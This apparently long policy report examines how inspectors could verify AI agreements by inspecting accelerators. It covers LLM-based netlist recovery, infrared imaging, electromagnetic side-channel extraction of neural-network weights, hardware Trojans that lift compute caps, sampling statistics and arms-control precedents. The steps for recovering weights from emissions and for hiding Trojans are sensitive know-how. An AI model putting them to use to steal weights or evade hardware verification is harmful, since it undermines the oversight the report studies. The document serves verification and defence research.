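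Language models have recently made some of this work much easier. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) describes a method that divides a netlist into pieces, each containing all the gates that determine the next value of a group of related registers, the chip's small internal memories. A separate AI agent rewrites each piece as short, readable code. Other software then tries to prove that the code behaves exactly like the gates. If it finds a difference, the agent gets the counterexample and can try again. Further agents assemble the proven pieces, with a new proof after each step.

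Code that only restated the gates in a different notation would also pass the proof. Efe and colleagues therefore count a run as successful only if the code also has at least 60% fewer basic logic operations than the netlist. They tested 21 combinations of a model and a design, and the method succeeded at least once in 17 of them. When they gave the models the whole netlist at once, only six combinations succeeded. The method succeeded in 88 of 119 runs, and its median cost with the cheapest model was less than a dollar.

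Many of the test designs are public, so the models might have memorised some of them. Efe and colleagues removed all the original names, blocked web access and added two unpublished designs, and the method still did better than giving the models the whole netlist. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the result. *RTLREX* (2026) presents another method that uses a language model to recover such code.

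The designs are tiny compared with an AI chip. The largest, part of Intel's 80386 processor from 1985, has 20,794 gates. An earlier version of the method recovered it in one of two runs, for about $25. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, enough for billions of gates even if much of the die is memory. An analyst could divide the chip up and study each repeated unit once, so the gap is smaller than these numbers suggest. But even a small design can be hard to recover. Two of the three main models failed in every run on a controller with just 111 gates, though the third succeeded every time.

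The method also assumes that the netlist is correct. The proof shows that the code matches the netlist, so if a speck of dust has changed a gate in the netlist, the code will reproduce the mistake. An analyst might notice that the recovered code makes no sense and go back to the images. That would be a useful way to find errors, though Efe and colleagues did not test it.

Designers can make the analysis harder. In the experiments, rearranging the gates without changing their function did not stop the method. However, the method could not recover the original design when the true function of some cells was hidden, or when the circuit needed a secret key to work properly. A host would have to build in such defences before manufacture, and they could make the chip larger or slower.

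### What a recovered layout leaves out

Commercial teardowns usually have a simpler purpose than copying a design. Hepp and colleagues distinguish taking a product apart to identify its components, analysing the technology used to make a chip, and extracting its circuits. Extracting circuits requires far more images than either of the others. In 2024, the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator, and found a die made by TSMC. The finding mattered for export controls, but identifying a chip's manufacturer doesn't require understanding its circuits.

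Even a complete and correct layout lacks much of what someone would need to copy the chip, including the manufacturing process. A cross-section shows which materials the factory used and how thick each layer is, but not the temperatures, gases and hundreds of steps that produced them.

The netlist is easier than the layout to move to another factory. Efe and colleagues note that the netlist is enough to clone a design, because software can rebuild the same logic from a different factory's cells. But engineers would still have to redesign the parts that depend closely on the manufacturing process, such as the memory and the high-speed links to other chips.

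The thief also does not get the original hardware description. The recovered code may be short and behave correctly, but the original names and comments are not in the silicon, and the model has made up new names. The silicon does not contain the tests the designers used to check each change, so improving the copy is risky. It also does not contain the design tools or most of the software that translates AI programs into instructions for the chip.

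Copying a whole accelerator therefore takes much longer than imaging it. After perhaps a year of extraction in a very well-equipped laboratory, the rival would have to correct the netlist, adapt it to a factory, manufacture the chip and write software for it. The earlier assumption that copying an accelerator takes three years seems plausible, though three years may be too short. A saboteur can skip nearly all of this work and extract one small block, which might take only weeks or months. Once a rival has a few samples, the chip's complexity therefore gives the host little protection against sabotage.

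## How can design secrets leak even when the inspector lacks time to analyse the chip?

A well-equipped laboratory needs months to reverse-engineer a whole accelerator, but an inspector's government can study whatever she brings home for as long as it likes. She may also want much less than the whole design, or collect the design piece by piece over many visits. A running chip also gives off signals that she can record without opening it.

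### Evidence that leaves the site

In the example data centre, the inspector has about 15 seconds for each accelerator. This limit protects the design only if no accelerator, image or recording leaves the building. An inventory would show that an accelerator was missing, but not that someone had taken a photograph.

In February 2026, three engineers were in court in California, accused of stealing trade secrets from Google and other companies, according to the US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. Google's security systems had detected one of them in 2023, and the company cut off her access. According to San Jose Inside's *Three Iranians Charged with Stealing Trade Secrets from Google*, prosecutors allege that she and another defendant then spent months photographing hundreds of screens of confidential information.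 The allegations are unproven, but they show why hosts worry about cameras.

An infrared camera can also see more of a chip than the naked eye, because the blank back of the silicon is transparent to infrared light. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used this method to photograph a Jetson Orin Nano, which belongs to the same family of small Nvidia computers as the module in the Russian missile. They could pick out the GPU's main processing blocks, the four subdivisions of each block and the memory beside them. Infrared light is too coarse to show individual transistors, so nobody could extract a netlist from such a picture. But the picture shows how the designers divided the silicon between arithmetic and memory, and a laboratory could use it to decide where to look on a stolen chip.

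The host's best defence is to forbid cameras, samples and the inspector's own instruments, and to search people on the way out. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further. It assumes that the inspector's government wants to steal the host's secrets, and proposes that confidential data never leave the site, even in encrypted form. The parties would also monitor who enters and which devices each person handles. An inspector can still remember what she saw, but nobody can memorise a netlist with billions of gates. Without her own instruments, however, she has to trust the host's.

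### Secrets small enough to remember

A complex design is hard to steal as a whole, but some of its most valuable parts are small. A 256-bit key can be written as 64 hexadecimal characters, which a person who saw them could memorise. A saboteur may need only the design of the circuit block that checks firmware. The main specifications of an accelerator, such as its memory speed and the number of chips it can work with, fit on one page.

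Written descriptions of a chip can be valuable even without images of its circuits. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he had copied more than 2,000 pages to a personal account. They described the architecture and functions of Google's in-house AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, though the department's account does not show that he could have done so. But the documents explained how the parts of the system fit together, which an analyst would otherwise have to work out from millions of unnamed gates.

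The host can replace some stolen secrets. Baker and colleagues point out that cryptographic systems commonly let the owner revoke a key, so a theft need not cause permanent damage. The host has to notice the theft first, though. They also mention an unfixable flaw that researchers found in the permanent start-up code of Apple devices. If an inspector learned of such a flaw, the host could only replace the chips or guard them more closely.

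A specification can't be revoked once disclosed. The host should therefore settle in advance which figures the agreement requires it to declare, and should assume that the inspector's government will keep them.

### Many visits, many small pieces

A check that gives the inspector only a yes or a no can still reveal up to one bit of information. If she could choose her questions freely, 256 answers might be enough to work out a 256-bit key. At one check a day, that would take less than nine months.

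In practice, most answers carry much less than one bit. If a check has probability *p* of a "yes", its answer carries on average −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits. When both sides expect the host to pass 99% of the time, this is about 0.08 bits, and 256 bits would take nearly 3,200 checks. Even then, the inspector would mostly have learned about compliance. The danger comes from letting her redesign the test after each answer. Baker and colleagues consider human auditors who work this way so that they can follow up suspicious results, and suggest limiting how much information the auditors receive. A limit of a few thousand bits would protect model weights well, since these can fill terabytes, but it would not stop the theft of a key.

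An inspector could also accumulate physical samples. One who managed to remove a broken accelerator on each monthly visit would have 60 after five years, the number a laboratory might want.

But the risk of discovery also accumulates. Cankaya considers a covert adversary, one that will cheat only if it expects to stay hidden. If the host has an independent 5% chance of catching each theft, it has a 95% chance of catching at least one in 60 attempts. That risk could deter a government that has other reasons to keep the agreement alive. It does not deter an inspector who only looks and remembers, since she does nothing the host could catch. Before each visit, the host should therefore check what the new information would reveal when combined with everything it has already shown.

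### Signals from a running chip

Information can also escape through a side channel, a physical effect of computing such as power use or electromagnetic emission. Mittelsteadt wants to use one such effect, Van Eck radiation, for verification. Unshielded electronics emit this weak electromagnetic radiation in patterns that depend on the code they run. After inspecting a drone, the inspector would attach a sensor that builds a "dictionary" of the approved software's patterns. The sensor would compare later emissions with the dictionary and alert her to anything unfamiliar, which could mean that someone had changed the code.

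Mittelsteadt cites research funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, that used a similar method to detect malware more than 99% of the time. He warns that worn circuits and nearby radar could also change the emissions, and that engineers still need to study how well the method works with machine learning.

Mittelsteadt's proposal again relies on complexity to protect the design. He accepts that emissions can carry code, but he expects a recording to be too garbled for anyone to piece the algorithms together. Computers run several programs at once, so their signals overlap, and the recorded instructions mean little to someone who doesn't know the processor. He thinks the sensor could still detect a change without exposing the code.

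Limited inspection time is unlikely to protect an AI chip's secrets, because the chip repeats the same few operations an enormous number of times. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) found that the steps of a neural network correspond closely to patterns in a GPU's magnetic emissions, and they used those patterns to recover the network's structure. *BarraCUDA* (2023) describes how to recover the weights as well.

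Horvath and colleagues needed far fewer recordings than *BarraCUDA* to do this. They held a probe right above the GPU of the Jetson Orin Nano while it ran a small network with two layers. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the network on many known inputs and record the emissions each time.
2. Take one unknown weight and try all 256 values it could have. For each value, calculate how many bits would flip in the chip's registers with each input.
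3. Compare these predictions with the recordings. Flipping more bits takes more energy, so over many recordings the correct value should match the signal best.

One might expect the GPU's parallel work to drown out any single weight. But in this network, each instruction produced 16 results that depended on the same weight and different inputs. Horvath and colleagues added up the predicted flips for all of them:

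*P* = HD(*s*₁, *s*₁′) + … + HD(*s*₁₆, *s*₁₆′)

Here *s* and *s*′ are the contents of a register before and after the instruction, and HD is the number of bits that differ. The sum matched the signal better than a prediction for one result alone. Combining several moments when the chip used the same weight helped further, so the repetition that makes the chip fast also made the weights easier to extract. In one example, just over 10,000 recordings were enough, whereas *BarraCUDA* had needed millions.

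The attack recovered all 288 weights of the first layer, but stealing a large model would be much harder. The attack relied on chosen inputs, with three out of every four set to zero, and an attacker has less control over the numbers inside a language model. A model with a billion weights also has more than three million times as many as that layer.

The results were weaker still at a distance. Horvath and colleagues pointed an antenna at a consumer GPU running a language model with about a billion weights. They could use the emissions to count the tokens (words and word fragments) that the model produced. They also tried to identify single weights from one metre away and through glass, assuming they already knew the seven weights before each one. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first out of 5,106 candidates in one case, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. They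 conclude that weights leak at this distance but that exploiting the leak is not yet practical.

Most of this evidence concerns what emissions reveal about the workload, and less of it concerns the circuits. Horvath and colleagues cite Gongye, Luo and colleagues (2024), who used side channels to help reverse-engineer an encrypted design for an AI accelerator. An antenna can also pick up a chip's clock frequency, which helps an inspector estimate the speed of an accelerator with no public data sheet. Cryptographic keys are probably at greater risk than the rest of the design, because a key is small enough to recover completely and because, according to *BarraCUDA*, researchers developed side-channel analysis in the 1990s to extract keys from smartcards.

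A visitor cannot do any of this without instruments, so the host's ban on instruments works here. A permanent sensor is more dangerous because it can collect millions of recordings without anyone holding a probe. Horvath and colleagues say that metal shielding would stop the leak at a distance, but Mittelsteadt's sensor works only if no shield blocks it. If the sensor is inside the shield, the host has to trust it. Designers can also protect the chip by mixing random numbers into its calculations or shuffling their order. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) proposes adding side-channel protection to Google's Edge TPUs, which are small AI accelerators. But the better such measures hide a chip's activity, the less a monitoring sensor can detect.

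A better solution is to keep the recordings away from the inspector. Cankaya would install sensors that look for suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers and send the inspector only an alarm. Mittelsteadt's sensor could work the same way once it has its dictionary. But someone has to record the normal emissions to build the dictionary. If the inspector does this, she obtains the raw signal, and if the host does it, she has to trust the host's recording. Unlike the signal's complexity, equipment that both sides have checked could solve this problem.

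### Code that inspectors can copy but not read

Mittelsteadt also considers obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still works but engineers cannot understand it. An inspector could keep a copy of the scrambled code and compare it with the drone's code on her next visit. He admits that, according to DARPA, the best techniques took only about a day to undo. Even with perfect scrambling, someone who had the code could run it to learn what it does, or search it for weaknesses. He therefore thinks it is probably safer to give the inspector only a cryptographic fingerprint of the code.

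Cryptographers have since made theoretical progress on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that if two programs of equal size do the same thing, nobody can tell which one a scrambled version came from. In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai presented the first construction whose security follows from well-studied mathematical assumptions. But these constructions have been far too slow for software like a drone's.

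For circuits, the evidence since then mostly suggests that attackers have the advantage. Of the defences that Efe and colleagues tested against language models, only hidden cell functions and secret keys protected the original design. A host should not count on ordinary complexity to protect a design.

### Designs that rivals may already have

Some of these leaks may not matter if the rival already has the design. Anyone can buy a commercial GPU and take it apart. Baker and colleagues add that much of the leading AI chip designers' intellectual property has reportedly been stolen, which they think may limit the harm of deliberately disclosing a design.

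The public evidence for large-scale theft is mixed. In 2022, hackers calling themselves Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms company data was stolen in cyberattack last week* (2022) reported the company's confirmation that they had taken employees' passwords and "some Nvidia proprietary information". The hackers claimed to have complete chip files for all recent Nvidia GPUs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nvidia Admits Hackers Stole Employee and Internal Data*. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked* describes a threat to publish 250 gigabytes that supposedly included the hardware description and details of a security processor, but notes that the files might be encrypted. In an earlier theft from the chip designer AMD, a hacker demanded $100 million for files that turned out to be incomplete and unintelligible. Ding's conviction is firmer evidence, but his documents date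 from 2023 at the latest.

These cases weaken one objection to inspections, because they show that a rival can get design files through hackers or employees without sending an inspector. If the host's own staff can copy 2,000 pages unnoticed, a closely watched visit may add little to the risk.

But the host of an in-house accelerator should not assume that its design has already leaked. A theft from Nvidia reveals nothing about that accelerator, and a thief who obtained the accelerator's design files may not have shared them with the inspector's government. Even a government that has the files may be unsure whether they are complete, and an inspection could help it check. The argument that anyone can buy the chip does not apply, since the host has never sold one.

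Ageing gives an in-house chip more protection against copying, but little against sabotage. Banning cameras, samples and instruments is the most reliable response for an in-house chip, because it works whether or not the design is already known elsewhere. It also hampers the inspector the most, because the inspector has no other source of samples.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security engineers have long distrusted protection that depends on an opponent's ignorance. In 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captures the system. The modern version of his rule is that only the key should need to be secret. An army can change a key quickly, but replacing every cipher machine takes years. A public method also lets outsiders look for mistakes before an enemy finds them.

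The rule applies fully to circuits that protect something else, such as those that store keys or check firmware. If these are safe only because nobody understands them, the host has to keep guessing how good its rivals' engineers and tools are. The rule also applies to the verification equipment. Baker and colleagues note that publishing how this equipment works lets experts test it but also helps a host find ways to fool it, so they suggest publishing some details and keeping others secret.

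The rest of an accelerator's design, including its arithmetic units, is a trade secret. The rule allows the host to keep it secret, just as it allows an army to keep its messages secret, because that is the information the system exists to protect. But the rule does mean that the host should protect the design with measures that still work when the inspector knows about them, such as locked rooms, searches and a strict count of spare chips, rather than rely on her not understanding what she sees.

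Once a chip leaves the host's control, encryption can't protect its design as it would an army's message, because a working chip has to contain its own circuits and a laboratory can image them without any key. Circuits that need a secret key to work properly come closest to encrypting the design. They could hide part of it from a thief, but the host would also have to keep the key from the thief.

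## Can an inspector who does not understand a chip tell whether it complies?

A chip's complexity can protect its design without ruining the inspection only if the inspector can still judge compliance from what she sees. But a violation built into the circuits is as hard to see as the design itself, so an inspector who can't identify the arithmetic units in the host's chip won't find a hidden switch next to them either.

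Inspectors need little understanding of a chip to count it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say they think inspectors could start counting chips immediately, using site visits and security cameras. They are more cautious about chips that report their own location, because anyone who extracted a chip's private key could fake its location reports.

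Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, distinguishes a duty to declare every chip from a duty to keep certain features in each one. To check the declarations, inspectors pick identification numbers at random and the host shows them the matching chips. To check the features, inspectors have to establish that nobody has tampered with the chips, and Baker says researchers still have to develop an affordable and secure way to do this. When inspectors check how the host uses its chips, hidden circuits matter most if the inspectors rely on data the chips produce about themselves.

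### False specifications

Even a correct chip count is misleading if the host lies about what each chip can do. A host that declares half the real speed of its accelerators appears to own half as much computing power as it really does.

Baker and colleagues suggest comparing a new chip with known ones for a rough check. For a precise check, a laboratory would image a chip, work out how many operations it can do per clock cycle, and measure the clock speed separately, for example from electromagnetic emissions. Suppose the images show 250,000 multipliers that each do two operations per cycle, and the clock runs at 1.6 billion cycles a second. The chip can do 800 trillion operations a second, so a declaration of 400 trillion would be false unless the host has permanently disabled half the multipliers.

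The host could run the clock slowly while the inspector measures it, so she would have to measure it during normal work. Otherwise, this kind of hidden violation is relatively easy to detect, because she only has to recognise one circuit and count its copies, and the host cannot easily hide a quarter of a million of them.

### Hardware Trojans

A hardware Trojan, a hidden change to the circuits, can be much smaller. Puschner and colleagues give kill switches and information leaks as examples, and say that the US Department of Defense first discussed such changes publicly in 2005. Under an AI agreement, a Trojan might lift the cap on how fast an accelerator exchanges data, or make the chip sign a false report about its software.

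Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a well-made Trojan, because it can stay inactive until the host sends a secret signal. If the signal is a 64-bit number, testing a billion numbers a second would take about 585 years to cover them all. The host can't remove a Trojan with a software update, so a state that inherits or buys the chips would have the Trojan until it scraps the chips.

Dorschel and colleagues showed that a Trojan can be inserted by replacing just two or three standard cells, the ready-made gates of a digital chip. They made the change in the design files of a small open-source processor. The altered processor would not have enforced its limits on what programs may do. They did not manufacture it, and a Trojan that waits for a secret signal would need considerably more cells.

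### When the designer is the suspect

Most research on Trojans assumes that the designer is honest and that someone at the factory or in transit is not. Everyone can then trust the designer's layout, and the only question is whether the chip matches it.

In the example data centre, the host designed the accelerators and may also control the factory. Baker and colleagues conclude that an inspector would have to check both that the chip matches its declared design and that the design contains no backdoor. Several of the computer security experts they interviewed said this differs from the threats they usually plan for, because the designer, the factory, the data centre's operator and its users might all be working for the same government.

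Software can check whether a chip matches its declared design without anyone understanding the circuits. Checking the declared design itself for a backdoor requires someone to work out what the design does, because there is no trusted original to compare it with. If the declared design contained a backdoor, every accelerator built from it would contain the backdoor too and would still pass the comparison.

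A dishonest designer can also pass off a deliberate way around the cap as a mistake, because complex chips often go on sale with design errors. If the inspector finds it, the host can apologise for the bug and promise to fix it in the next generation, and the inspector may never be able to show that it was deliberate. An agreement could treat any way around the cap as a violation, whatever the host intended.

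### Checking the silicon and the design

Baker and colleagues, whose study is a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, outline how inspectors might do both checks:

1. The host discloses the relevant parts of the design, from the hardware description to the layout.
2. Inspectors choose chips at random, and a laboratory delayers and images them.
3. Software compares the images with the declared layout.
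4. The inspectors check that the layout contains exactly the circuits in the netlist, and that the netlist matches the hardware description.
5. Engineers search the design for backdoors, using tests, simulated attacks and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a design has a stated property.

An inspector without the declared layout would need as long to find a violation as a spy would need to extract the design. Having the layout makes her laboratory's task easier than the spy's.

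The fourth step is still an open research problem. The inspectors could extract the circuits from the images, but this introduces errors. Or they could rerun the design software on the hardware description and check whether it produces the same layout. But the software does not always produce the same result twice, and a single modern design can require 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

The last step, a proof, covers only the property that someone has stated. To prove that the cap works, engineers would have to define it precisely in terms of the chip's signals, including every route by which data could leave. Baker and colleagues describe formal verification as labour-intensive and hard to apply to complex hardware, though they expect AI to make it cheaper. Efe and colleagues used language models to recover readable code from small netlists, and these models could be as useful to an inspector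 as to a spy.

Baker and colleagues call the hardware steps technically ambitious and warn that the whole process may be slow and expensive. Inspectors could instead watch the chips being made. Harack and colleagues expect the leading chip designers, the manufacturers and their governments to resist this, because observers could learn the trade secrets that keep these companies ahead.

The host also has to disclose a lot. Baker and colleagues think this may matter less than it first appears to, because some chip designs have reportedly been stolen already, outside scrutiny could make customers trust the product more, and AI tools could help find flaws in the disclosed design. This reasoning makes sense for a company that sells GPUs, but a host that keeps its accelerators in-house has no customers to reassure. It would gain more from disclosing only the relevant parts, if the two sides could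 agree on which ones.

The host could also reveal the design only to equipment that keeps it confidential and reports the result of the check. Baker and colleagues point out that the inspector would first need some other reason to trust that equipment.

### Finding changes in images

Puschner and colleagues tested the comparison between images and layouts on four real chips, from the 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre generations. They split into two teams, and the red team changed ten cells in each chip's layout file, which creates the same mismatch as changing the chip itself. In four of the ten changes, one version of the layout had a logic cell where the other had only filler. The other six replaced one logic cell with another. Across the four chips, the 40 changes were scattered among 3.4 million cells.

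The blue team had to find the changes using images of the transistor layer, taken from the back of each chip. To find extra cells, its software searched for vias, the small vertical connections that logic cells have and filler cells lack. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell with an example of the type named in the layout. The software found 37 of the 40 changes, including all 16 extra cells. The three it missed were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. The search for extra cells also raised 21 false alarms. Once the images were ready, the software took two to five hours per chip.

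Dorschel and colleagues later ran an improved method on the same images. It reduces each cell to the positions of its vias and averages about 50 examples of each type, so that dust and noise largely cancel out. The software then raises an alarm if a cell fits another type clearly better than the type named in the layout. The results for replaced cells were:

| Generation | Found by Puschner and colleagues | False alarms | Found by Dorschel and colleagues | False alarms |
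|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method missed nothing. Dorschel and colleagues write that it also reduced false alarms on three of the four chips, but their table shows a reduction on only two. On the 65-nanometre chip, the software misclassified bright specks as vias. The researchers recommend using both methods together, because the two tend to fail for different reasons.

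These results are encouraging for an inspector who has the layout. However, the red team placed its changes at random, whereas a cheating host would choose the ones hardest to see. The images also showed only one layer, so a change confined to the wiring above it would probably have gone unnoticed.

### Cells that look the same

Dorschel and colleagues also examined which changes the method could never find because the exchanged cells look the same from the back. The 28-nanometre chip had five pairs of cells with identical via patterns, the 90- and 40-nanometre chips had one each, and the 65-nanometre chip had none. The improved method missed most exchanges within these pairs when the researchers tested them. It had scored perfectly on the original test only because the red team happened not to use these pairs.

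Sharper images would not distinguish cells whose patterns are identical. Puschner and colleagues had hoped that better microscopes and software would improve detection, and Dorschel and colleagues agree that these would reduce the noise. Imaging the lowest wiring layer as well would separate some of the similar pairs, though probably not those in which one cell gives the opposite output of the other. Special techniques that show where the factory has added the trace chemicals that control how silicon conducts might distinguish more pairs, but applying them evenly to a whole chip would be costly.

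Dorschel and colleagues predict that the problem will get worse in newer generations of chips, because cells become more regular as they shrink. The prediction is plausible, but it is based on a single set of cells at 28 nanometres, and recent AI chips are several generations newer.

Designers can avoid the problem, with little effect on the chip, by not using these cells. When Dorschel and colleagues excluded all nine cell types in the five pairs from the 28-nanometre design, the chip's area grew by 0.013%, its timing worsened by 0.047% and its power use rose by 0.022%.

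They had an honest designer in mind, but the same rule should also work against a dishonest host. Suppose the agreement bans the nine cell types and the inspector confirms, with a simple search, that the declared netlist contains none of them. If the host secretly puts one into the silicon, it must replace a cell that looks different, so the comparison can find it. But the host has to follow the rule before manufacture, so the rule would not help with the 10,000 accelerators already in the data centre. It also would not stop changes other than swapped cells, such as altered wiring.

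### How many chips to destroy

Harack and colleagues know of no way to image an advanced chip completely without destroying it, so an inspector can only check a sample. They also know of no way to prove that two chips are identical, which means that an inspector who finds nothing wrong with one chip can only estimate how likely the others are to be altered.

If the host has altered a share *p* of its chips and the inspector picks *n* of them at random, the probability that her sample includes at least one altered chip is

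1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1% of the chips are altered, the inspector needs a random sample of 299 to have at least a 95% chance of including an altered one. If 0.1% are altered, she needs 2,995.

The table applies this to the 10,000 accelerators. The replacement price of $30,000 per chip is a guess, because nobody sells this accelerator. The last column is based on a single 60-beam microscope, which would take a little over a week to image a whole accelerator at the speeds estimated earlier, not counting delayering.

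| Altered chips | Samples for a 95% chance | Price of the samples | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (50%) | 5 | $150,000 | 5 weeks |
| 500 (5%) | 59 | $1.8 million | 14 months |
| 100 (1%) | 299 | $9 million | 6 years |
| 10 (0.1%) | 2,995 | $90 million | 61 years |

(The formula slightly exaggerates the larger samples, because the inspector cannot pick the same chip twice. For ten altered chips out of 10,000, about 2,590 would do.)

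These numbers fit Nitze's standard, which requires the inspector to detect a violation before the violator benefits from it. In the earlier example, a forbidden training run would take six months on 5,000 chips. If the host had lifted the cap on that many, the inspector would need to destroy only five and could have the images in about five weeks. With 500 altered chips, the run would take five years, and she would need 14 months. She needs a smaller sample when more chips have been altered, which is also when the run would finish sooner. The destroyed chips would cost little compared with the data centre, and the laboratory would probably cost more than the chips.

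Sampling fails when a few altered chips are enough to defeat verification. Harack and colleagues give the example of one modified device that lets an outsider into a protected group of AI chips, where large amounts of data are unencrypted. To have a 95% chance of finding one altered accelerator among 10,000, the inspector would have to destroy 9,500 of them.

The formula also assumes that the laboratory recognises every altered chip it examines. If it recognises only half of them, the sample needed when 1% of chips are altered rises from 299 to 598. If the host has exchanged only cells that look identical, no sample is large enough, because the laboratory cannot recognise any of the altered chips.

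False alarms add to the inspector's work, but comparing several samples would rule out many of them. Dust settles in different places on each chip, while a change made at the factory appears in the same place on every chip printed from the altered template.

The host must also be unable to swap an altered chip for a clean one after the inspector has chosen it. Baker proposes that the inspector choose chips by identification number and that video surveillance cover data centres, storage and transport. Some inspections would take place soon after production, before the host has had much time to tamper.

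Finally, destroying chips for inspection gives the inspector the samples that the host has been trying to keep from her. A laboratory might want 60 chips to extract the whole design, and the table has her inspecting 59. The host could hardly let them leave the country. It would probably insist on a joint laboratory on its own territory, with no chips or images ever taken out, and the inspector would then have to make sure that the host had not tampered with the equipment.

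### Smaller and simpler things to inspect

The inspector's task would be much easier if compliance depended on a small part of the chip, such as a security module. Baker and colleagues note that open-source designs for such modules already exist. A public design would contain no secrets for the host to protect, and independent engineers could check it for backdoors before anyone manufactured it. At the speed assumed earlier, one single-beam microscope would image a block of one square millimetre in about two days, so 59 samples would take less than four months.

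But Baker and colleagues warn that the module might be a decoy. The chip could contain a perfect copy of the public design while other circuits do the real work. So the inspector has to trace the module's connections into the rest of the chip and confirm that the chip cannot bypass it. For a module that signs reports about software, this might mean checking the circuits that load and run programs. For a cap on data exchange, she would have to check every route out of the chip, and much of the original problem would remain.

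Designers could also make the whole chip easier to inspect. Dorschel and colleagues want manufacturers to give every type of cell a different via pattern, preferably with some minimum difference between any two types. This would preserve the speed of a modern chip and make the comparison with its layout more reliable, but it would not reveal a backdoor in the declared design.

A more drastic option is to use chips with much larger features and fewer layers, which laboratories can image reliably. Harack and colleagues expect such chips to perform worse, especially as AI accelerators and in their network equipment, where recent progress has been fastest. Few hosts would rebuild a data centre around them. These chips are better suited to small devices that only monitor other chips.

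Designers can also lay out a chip to give an attacker fewer opportunities for changes, though they cannot remove them all. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* reports a contest that used a 7-nanometre process, much closer to those used for current AI chips than the four in the imaging experiments. Four teams with 23 chip designers in total tried to secure layouts before manufacture, while three experts kept inventing new ways to insert Trojans. Even the best-optimised layouts had some weaknesses the experts could exploit. A cheating host, unlike these designers, would not be trying to keep Trojans out.

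Inspectors can use infrared light to check chips without destroying them. Horvath and colleagues used it to photograph the main blocks of a small Nvidia chip. Dorschel and colleagues cite a 2023 proposal by Andrew Huang for inspecting chips in place with infrared light, but note that the resolution is limited. An infrared image could reveal an extra block or a different arrangement of memory. It would not reveal a few swapped cells unless the manufacturer had built in optical markers that identify each type of cell, as other researchers have proposed.

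An inspector could photograph far more chips than she could destroy. If removing and refitting each cooler takes half an hour, one technician could prepare 2,995 accelerators in about 1,500 hours, and all of them could go back into service. The inspector could then reserve the microscope for a few dozen chips, to look for changes too small to see in infrared. The host would have to make an exception to its ban on cameras.

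## How have inspectors in other arms-control agreements measured things they were not allowed to see?

Chemical companies and missile forces have let in foreign inspectors for decades, although both have secrets. The negotiators of the inspection treaties protected those secrets by restricting where inspectors go, what they bring and what they measure, rather than by relying on inspectors not to understand what they saw.

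### Managed access in chemical plants

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, a member state that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge" inspection of any facility on its territory, declared or undeclared, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California explains. The host has to let the inspectors in. But according to a summary from the Indian think tank IDSA (2013), it also has the right to protect sensitive installations and confidential information. Diplomats call this compromise managed access. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the host may, for example:

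- clear papers out of offices, log off computers and put covers over equipment, which the rules call shrouding
- limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals listed in the Convention, or the products these break down into
- let the inspectors pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them.

The limit on samples protects the plant's product, which may be a trade secret. A chemist with a sample and the right instruments could identify the product, but the limit lets her learn only whether a listed chemical is present. A host that covers something must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in another way, so it can't simply cover everything. The inspectors have 84 hours unless the host agrees to more.

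Confidentiality rules also bind inspectors after they leave. The Chemical Weapons Convention's annex on confidential information is as legally binding as its main text, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis*. Each inspection starts with a briefing of up to three hours on access restrictions and confidentiality, according to guidance from NACWC, India's authority for the Convention. But no state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well managed access works against a determined cheat.

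Trade secrets caused more trouble in talks on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors. Negotiators spent years on a protocol to add them, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it thought inspections would endanger companies' confidential information. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) also attributes the protocol's failure to disputes over biodefence and export controls. He cites research by Vaynman and Volpe that biology is hard to inspect because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. AI accelerators are just as versatile. Chemical inspectors have an easier job because finding a nerve agent in a sample is strong evidence by itself.

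### Covers and counting rules in missile treaties

According to Baker, Soviet negotiators refused inspections in the first nuclear arms talks because they feared espionage. The two sides therefore watched each other's missiles with satellites. Inspections began with the INF Treaty and continued under START and New START, which limited long-range weapons. These treaties allowed between 10 and 28 inspections a year. Under the INF Treaty, a visit to a missile base could last at most 24 hours, or 32 if the host's escorts agreed.

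Inspectors mostly counted missiles and measured their length. The host country examined their equipment on arrival, and escorts stayed with them throughout. At bases for the SS-25, a missile that the INF Treaty allowed, inspectors could also measure the neutrons coming from a canister to determine whether it held a banned SS-20, which carried three warheads rather than the SS-25's one.

Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads on individual missiles. The host country opened the front end of the missile and laid a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count the bumps without seeing the warheads' shapes. START had relied more on counting rules, which assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads regardless of how many a particular missile carried.

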